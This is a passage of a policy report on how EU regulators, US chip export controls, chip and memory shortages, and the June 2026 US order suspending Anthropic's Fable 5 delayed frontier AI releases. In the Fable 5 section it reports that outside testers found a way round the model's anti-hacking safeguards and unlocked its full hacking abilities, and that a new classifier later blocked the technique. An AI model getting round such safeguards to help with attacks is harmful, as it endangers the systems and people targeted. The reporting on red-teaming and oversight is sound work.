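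OpenAI negotiated a return to Italy within a month, while DeepSeek disputed the Garante's authority over it. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model were already public, so anyone in Italy could download them and run the model without sending data to China. Neither of the Garante's orders visibly delayed the training of a model.

### Products that reached the EU late

The table shows some of the best-known gaps between a launch elsewhere, usually in the US, and a launch in the EU.

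| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Main known reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Irish regulator's questions for about the last month |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 10 months | Company choice |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | almost 18 months | Company choice, then an Irish request about training data |
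| Google AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | 26 March 2025 | 10 months | Company choice |
| OpenAI Advanced Voice Mode | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days | Company choice |
| Meta Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents | Open-ended | Company choice, citing uncertain rules |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Company choice, citing competition law |
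| OpenAI Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | Company choice |

"Company choice" means only that no regulator is known to have stopped the launch. The company may still have been afraid that one would.

Bard is the clearest case of a regulator causing a delay. Google planned to launch it in the EU in mid-June 2023, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies, said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched it about four weeks later than planned. Before the planned date, Google had already waited 12 weeks for its own reasons.

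Meta blamed the same Irish regulator for holding up its assistant. In June 2024 the regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta said that without those posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. Nine months later Meta launched the assistant in Europe with a model that had not been trained on those posts, so it could probably have launched much sooner.

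Apple said that the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, might force it to open its system to rivals in a way that endangered users' privacy. Apple's release of the same features on Macs in the EU in October 2024 gives this some support, because the law's strictest duties did not cover Macs. However, the European iPhone launch coincided with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so Apple may also have wanted to wait for those languages.

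Sora was also released late in Britain, which is outside the EU and not subject to its AI Act. GovAI's comparison of release dates is tentative about causes, but it is a better basis for general conclusions than a list of famous cases, which overrepresents long delays.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the articles involved:

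- **Article 91:** demand documents and other information.
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, with access to it if necessary.
- **Article 93:** order the developer to comply or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** fine the developer, up to the same maximum as for missing labels (3% of worldwide annual turnover for a large company).

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that an evaluation can take place before release. But the Act does not require a developer to wait for one, so the AI Office, unlike the CAC, has to act to stop a launch.

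The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One set went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data.

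By early December there was no public report of the AI Office restricting or recalling a general-purpose model or fining its developer, which is unsurprising after four months. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The office also faces American pressure. President Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act.

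### Development, access and the public's part

The Irish request to Meta came closest of any European intervention to slowing development. It kept European posts out of Meta's training data from June 2024 until May 2025. Meta continued to train new models during that time and released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, though the missing posts may have made those models slightly worse at European languages and local knowledge.

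Lost European sales would probably not slow development much either. A laboratory that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose about 8% of its annual revenue if it earned nothing there during a five-month launch delay. The actual loss would be far smaller, because most European customers would keep paying for the previous model. A developer waiting to release in China can also sell abroad in the meantime, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first for this reason.

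So these rules have mostly delayed local access. The AI Office could have effects outside Europe if it ordered a developer to fix a dangerous model and the developer preferred to fix it everywhere rather than maintain a separate European version. But the developer could also withhold the model from Europe, as Meta did with Llama.

Public alarm about the speed of AI had little to do with any of these delays. The Garante and the Irish regulator were enforcing privacy law. An organised campaign contributed to Meta's pause, which came days after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries, but those complaints were about consent. In China, officials worry about what a chatbot might tell the public, and the filing duty applies to services that could mobilise people.

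The demands on the AI Office are closer to the fears that Americans express in polls. Before the office's new powers began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. These demands come mostly from experts and politicians rather than the public, but ordinary people can now complain to the AI Office directly. If it ever restricts a model after many such complaints, the link to public alarm will be much easier to trace.

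## Access to chips and computing power

A developer with permission to release a model still needs chips to train it and to run it for customers. In 2026, Chinese laboratories could not freely buy the best chips because the US government restricted their export, and American laboratories could not buy enough because chip factories were at full capacity.

### How chips limit training and release

A short formula gives the length of a training run:

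*T* = *C* ÷ (*N* × *p* × *u*)

*T* is the time in seconds, *C* the total number of operations (basic calculations), *N* the number of chips, *p* the operations each chip can do per second, and *u* the share of that capacity the run uses. Chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other, so *u* is always below 1.

Take a run of 5×10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's model Grok 4. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and uses 40% of their capacity well:

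5×10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

With half the chips, the run takes 289 days. The developer could instead keep to its schedule by doing half the operations, so a shortage may lead to a weaker model rather than a late one.

Training and serving customers use the same chips. If the developer needs 40,000 of its 100,000 chips to answer users' questions, the training run takes 241 days on the other 60,000. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, a company short of chips can limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse service.

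### The export rules and their reversals

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but has changed the rules almost every year. CNAS (2025) outlines the early controls, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* covers the later decisions on memory and Nvidia's H200 chip.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China top chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells China slower versions, the A800 and H800 |
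| October 2023 | Extends the controls to those versions | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers use stockpiles, smuggled parts and slower substitutes |
| January 2025 | Caps chip exports to most countries (the AI Diffusion Rule) | The Trump administration never enforces the caps |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Washington relents in July, then Beijing discourages purchases |
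| January 2026 | Allows sales of the much stronger H200 | Beijing tells its companies to hold off |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for large data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies | Existing operators get 90 days to obtain licences |

Beijing shares responsibility for the shortage. It could have eased the shortage in 2026 by letting its companies buy the H200, but it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

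The November rule closed a very large gap, which had let Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries even though they could not import them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began examining these rentals in August, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3. A data centre now needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that the limit also applies across linked data centres.

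On the assumptions above, 750 chips would take 53 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Even 2×10²⁵ operations, about the most any Chinese developer had used for one model by October, would take them just over two years. Small unlinked clusters are still useful for experiments and serving customers, but not for training a frontier model.

The rule's effect depends on whether the Commerce Department enforces it. The department will decide licence applications case by case and has not said which factors it will consider. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* warns that a broad reading could exempt a lot of computing power. One operator with two big sites in Malaysia earns 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

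Officials adopted these controls to keep China's armed forces and AI companies behind America's, not because of public alarm about the speed of AI. The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a Chinese executive. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the executive used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Officials had long delayed the rule, so the scandal probably hastened it.

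Alarm about AI is indirectly connected to chip controls, though. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view of Anthropic and others that the US can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. Some of the people most worried about the pace of AI therefore support tighter controls on China.

### Delays at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had missed a planned May release of its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

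The complaints grew in late 2026. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected his company's shortage to get worse over the next two years. Both admissions are fairly credible, since neither helps the company with investors.

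Two smaller laboratories have more specific problems, which The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* describes from anonymous sources:

- **Z.ai (also called Zhipu)** planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed that date. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- **Moonshot** has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. If the company loses all its overseas computing power, K4 might not arrive until about the middle of the year.

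The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of Z.ai's missed date. One source blamed part of that delay on American safeguards against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). Moonshot's possible delay of five or six months would be a much clearer effect of the rule, but it is still a forecast. The company is looking for computing power in Europe and may find some.

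### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months in November.

The true gap may be larger, because these figures mostly compare release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap because American laboratories often keep their strongest models internal for longer than Chinese ones do. That is one writer's estimate, but an upward adjustment is probably right.

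The gap varies by skill. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of American models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 that gap was mostly six to ten months. The gap seems longer on extended attacks than on narrow tasks. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well below the newest frontier models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

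Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, doubted in October that export controls were working. It found that the top Chinese model scored only 3% below the best American one on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. But The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 and 83.4, and a small difference between high scores can represent months of work. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

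None of these figures shows how much of the gap the controls caused. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, offers a way to estimate it. America's top laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as China's, which IFP estimates should give them a 13-month lead. It thinks Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead through distillation, which leaves roughly the gap that the tests show.

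Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute lead corresponds to about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If the controls have deprived Chinese laboratories of between half and three-quarters of the chips they would otherwise have, they account for roughly three to six and a half months of delay. The share of chips lost is a guess. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

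Even the higher figure is a delay only to companies behind the frontier, because American companies have built every leading model since 2023. The controls may speed up the leaders slightly. In March 2026, when the rules on H200 sales to China were uncertain, Nvidia reassigned factory capacity reserved for the H200 to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese chips

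Chinese companies have found several ways round the controls. IFP estimates that renting chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at about a fifth of the total but a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. That is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

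Renting chips can be simple. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

Smuggling is harder to measure. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In 2026, Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits.

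Enforcement works when governments try. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Rented chips should be easier to police than smuggled ones, because about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor.

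ChinaTalk estimates that for every ten percentage points of rented computing power the November rule blocks, China's supply will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule blocks half, the delay will be between five and six months. These figures are for the delay in getting chips, so China's models should fall behind by less.

Chinese factories are unlikely to make up the shortfall quickly. American companies produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, partly because the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

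In the longer term, China's own chip production matters most. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the AI processors China uses in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, though part of that rise could come from falling imports. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would increase America's compute lead in 2027 from six times to 12 times, which would be worth about three extra months based on IFP's figures. By 2030 the lead could be 17 times if Chinese chipmaking goes badly, or five times if it goes well.

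### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories also get a lot out of the chips they have. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts think efficiency also helps explain the narrowing gap.

DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index after being trained with about 4×10²⁴ operations. Grok 3, which xAI announced a month later, also scored 139 but used nearly 90 times as many. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage in efficiency, because R1 reasons step by step before it answers and this version of Grok 3 did not. But even a much smaller advantage would make up for much of a shortage of chips.

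ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains why China has stayed so close to the United States in AI. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, so they should find more efficiency gains. American laboratories can also use the many methods DeepSeek has published, and a method that everyone adopts advances the whole field without closing the gap.

Chinese laboratories have also depended on better chips than the controls were supposed to allow. A former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, found signs that four of them had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a company can reach the frontier without such chips.

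### Shortages at American laboratories

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, Sam Altman said the company had run out of GPUs (the chips that run AI models). Customers who paid $200 a month got the model on 27 February, but those who paid $20 had to wait for OpenAI to add tens of thousands more GPUs and began to get access on 5 March.

A month later, a new image generator became so popular that OpenAI limited its use and made free users wait for several days. Altman said the chips were "melting". In July 2025, less than five months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service. It had already offered developers a cheaper model that did most tasks about as well. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its video app, Sora, and mentioned growing demand for compute as it narrowed its focus.

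Anthropic also rationed access, introducing weekly limits for heavy users in 2025 and stricter limits at busy hours in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was short of supply even as it expanded. Amazon, which rents computing power to many AI companies, does not expect to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027.

These shortages delayed access by days and made some products worse or shorter-lived. Their effect on development is harder to see, because no laboratory reports the training runs it could not start.

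### Why factories could not keep up

Power was the most common limit on new computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, but in 2026 chips became the tightest limit. A blocked data centre delays developers less when they would have lacked the chips to fill it. Power could become the tighter limit again, since Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are all getting worse in the US.

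TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its factories for the main generation of AI chips have run at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance. A new factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC also feared building too much. Like the big memory makers, it invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022.

Memory is just as scarce. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market, and they expand cautiously because earlier booms and busts bankrupted many of their competitors. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

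Shortages of power and chips can reinforce each other. A company that expects to run short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to build factories. Local opposition to data centres might therefore reduce the supply of chips several years later.

Analysts cut their forecast of Google's chip production for 2026 from four million to three million because TSMC could not assemble enough. The earlier formula for lost data-centre capacity can turn that into time. The supply of AI computing power roughly triples each year, so a lasting shortfall of a quarter costs about three months:

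ln(1 ÷ 0.75) ÷ ln(3) = 0.26 years

TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. If customers needed everything they ordered, the shortage has set back the industry's growth in computing power by about a year. But customers often order more than they need when they fear a shortage, so the true delay is probably well under a year. Progress in models should be delayed by less than this, because they also improve through better methods.

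The shortage of memory chips affects the frontier more than most other pressures, because the leading laboratories all depend on the same few factories. They can't escape it by moving to another state or country, although a rich laboratory can outbid the others. The shortage arose because memory makers cut their investment when they were losing money, not because of public alarm.

### Can better methods replace chips?

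Better algorithms reduce *C*, the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this number halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the period could be from five to 14 months. At that rate, a laboratory that lost half its chips could wait eight months and then train the same model in the original 145 days, but by then its rivals would be training a better one.

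*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency came from a few changes that save far more computing power at large scale than at small scale. If later advances follow the same pattern, they will help laboratories with many chips the most.

Efficiency gains have not ended the shortage, because companies use what they save to train bigger models and serve more customers. CNAS finds that the H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although older chips normally get much cheaper.

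AI that helps with research could loosen the limit further, but researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes four weeks of thinking and programming and six weeks of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks instead of ten. If the laboratory then loses half its chips, the experiments take 12 weeks and the whole project takes 12.4, longer than it took without AI.

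AI might also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs by choosing them better. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to see whether research labour can replace computing power. One of their models suggested that it can do so quite easily, but a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments suggested that it mostly cannot. The sample of four companies is too small to settle the question.

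Evidence from the laboratories is also mixed. METR credited AI assistance with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's score, which was above its usual trend, to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

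Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in an interview published on 29 November. He said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Progress may have changed in the six weeks between the accounts, though that is a short time. The October account deserves more weight because it included measurements, such as the finding that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

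## The US order of June 2026 and the staged release of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government kept most customers from using two finished models for two to three weeks each. A Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the public.

### Mythos Preview and the draft order

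In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes how the company gave it to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find weaknesses before attackers did. The model reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

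Anthropic said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version came out on 9 June, about two months after the announcement, though no law required Anthropic to wait.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that Mythos Preview caused a "sea change" in an administration that had wanted to leave AI companies alone. By early May, the White House was reportedly considering compulsory reviews before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies then agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

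A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review a model. The White House withdrew it over fears that it would weaken the US against China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank (cited in Your AI Reference, 2026). Trump said he did not want the government to slow innovation (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly called before he dropped the draft, though the White House has not confirmed this (Tech Jack Solutions, *No Gate, Just Sharing*).

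### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
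3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might have to wait longer. But a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty.

The order does not prohibit compulsory licences for AI models, although White House officials and many reporters describe it that way. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Just Security, a legal website, points out that the president could not have created a licensing system without a statute. The Commerce Department already had such a statute, the export control law, and used it ten days after the order.

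### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. It switched them off for all customers that evening but kept its older models available.

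Export controls can apply inside the US under the *deemed export* rule. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The company therefore needs the same permission to share it with a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as with a customer in Toronto. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that the rule can cover software that automatically passes a foreign employee's requests to the model.

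The Commerce Department can restrict a product without publishing a new rule by sending the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the product now requires a licence. It used one in 2025 to restrict an Nvidia chip. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter to Anthropic relied on the export control statute and on rules about military-intelligence uses, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. McGuire found it unclear how these powers extend to customers who only send questions to a model over the internet.

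Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. If an insurer in Ohio had one account shared by 500 employees, including a Brazilian on a work visa, Anthropic could not have safely served the insurer without knowing who was typing. It would have faced the same problem with every other business customer, so the only quick way to comply was to stop serving everyone.

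### Anthropic's objections and the government's reasons

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. An official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other testers had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the restricted version, and accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*).

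A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic made several objections in public:

- The reported weakness was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result.
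- The US government had itself helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.
- No developer can make safeguards perfect. If one narrow weakness justified a recall, Anthropic argued, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.
- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

Anthropic has better evidence than the government about the severity of the weakness. It tested rival models as well as its own, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made much the same argument in an open letter. The government has published no evidence for its claim that the weakness is more severe. It is harder to tell who was slow to respond on 12 June, because both accounts come mostly from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute.

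Although the order was meant to improve security, it also cut off Mythos 5's only outside users, who were defenders.

### The conditions for lifting the controls

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day.

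By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the shutdown, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

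The conditions covered much more than the repair. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to major new models, help from its technical staff and significant computing power. These promises will probably matter for longer than the 19-day shutdown, because they apply to models Anthropic has not yet built.

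### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began a limited preview that day instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the preview customers as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". Sam Altman was blunter in a memo to staff, quoted by The Information, in which he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is more credible because Altman wrote it for employees who would have to carry out the policy.

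Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview started with around 20 partners, fewer than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI complied but argued publicly that this kind of process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

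CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

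The delay was therefore 13 days at most. It may have been shorter, because OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release. One reason it gave for a phased launch was that its tests could not cover every way people might use the model.

| Model | Who went without it | Period in 2026 | Length | Who could enforce the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Everyone outside Glasswing | April to 9 June | About two months | Anthropic itself |
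| Fable 5 | All customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | Commerce Department |
| Mythos 5 | Selected US organisations | 12 to 26 June | About 14 days | Commerce Department |
| Mythos 5 | Other Glasswing partners | 12 June to at least mid-July | Over a month | Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | 26 June to 9 July | Up to 13 days | Nobody, formally |

The best estimate of the delay to the public frontier is about 19 days. Adding the delays to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gives 32 days, which is too high because they overlapped for five days and the public had Fable 5 from 1 July while it waited for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's own caution in the spring kept Mythos-level ability from the public for about three times the 19-day estimate.

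### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline but did not publish the result. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting in early August, officials showed companies the final document but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies essentially had to work from memory (Axios' *Scoop*, 9 September 2026).

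Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some details on 4 August, citing people who attended the briefings. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials share the review, and no single office is in charge.

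The length of any delay depends on when the review begins. Suppose a developer needs 40 more days for its own safety tests. The government's 30-day review causes no delay if it starts by day 10, but the model comes out 25 days late if the review starts on day 35. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes a delay more likely. But as with China's filings, an equal delay to every model would not increase the time between releases.

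GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, is the only later model publicly confirmed to have gone through the process. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted it for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI had released the model by 9 September. Axios describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, which GPT-5.6 had not reached. Yet there is no public sign that the government delayed Astra's release. The review may have fitted into OpenAI's own schedule, or the company may not have disclosed a delay.

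Other models may have gone through the review without any announcement, since neither companies nor officials have to disclose participation. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The government probably tested both models, judging by the promises Anthropic made in June.

The government may also struggle to test models properly. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the testing centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and a new informal duty to report to a White House office. It has also stopped publishing its research. A short-staffed centre could cause long delays or let models through without careful testing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

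### Voluntary review or a licence?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government sets the standards, helps decide who gets early access and influences when the public gets a model. Companies can refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Fable 5 order.

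Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really created involuntary preapproval from the start. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

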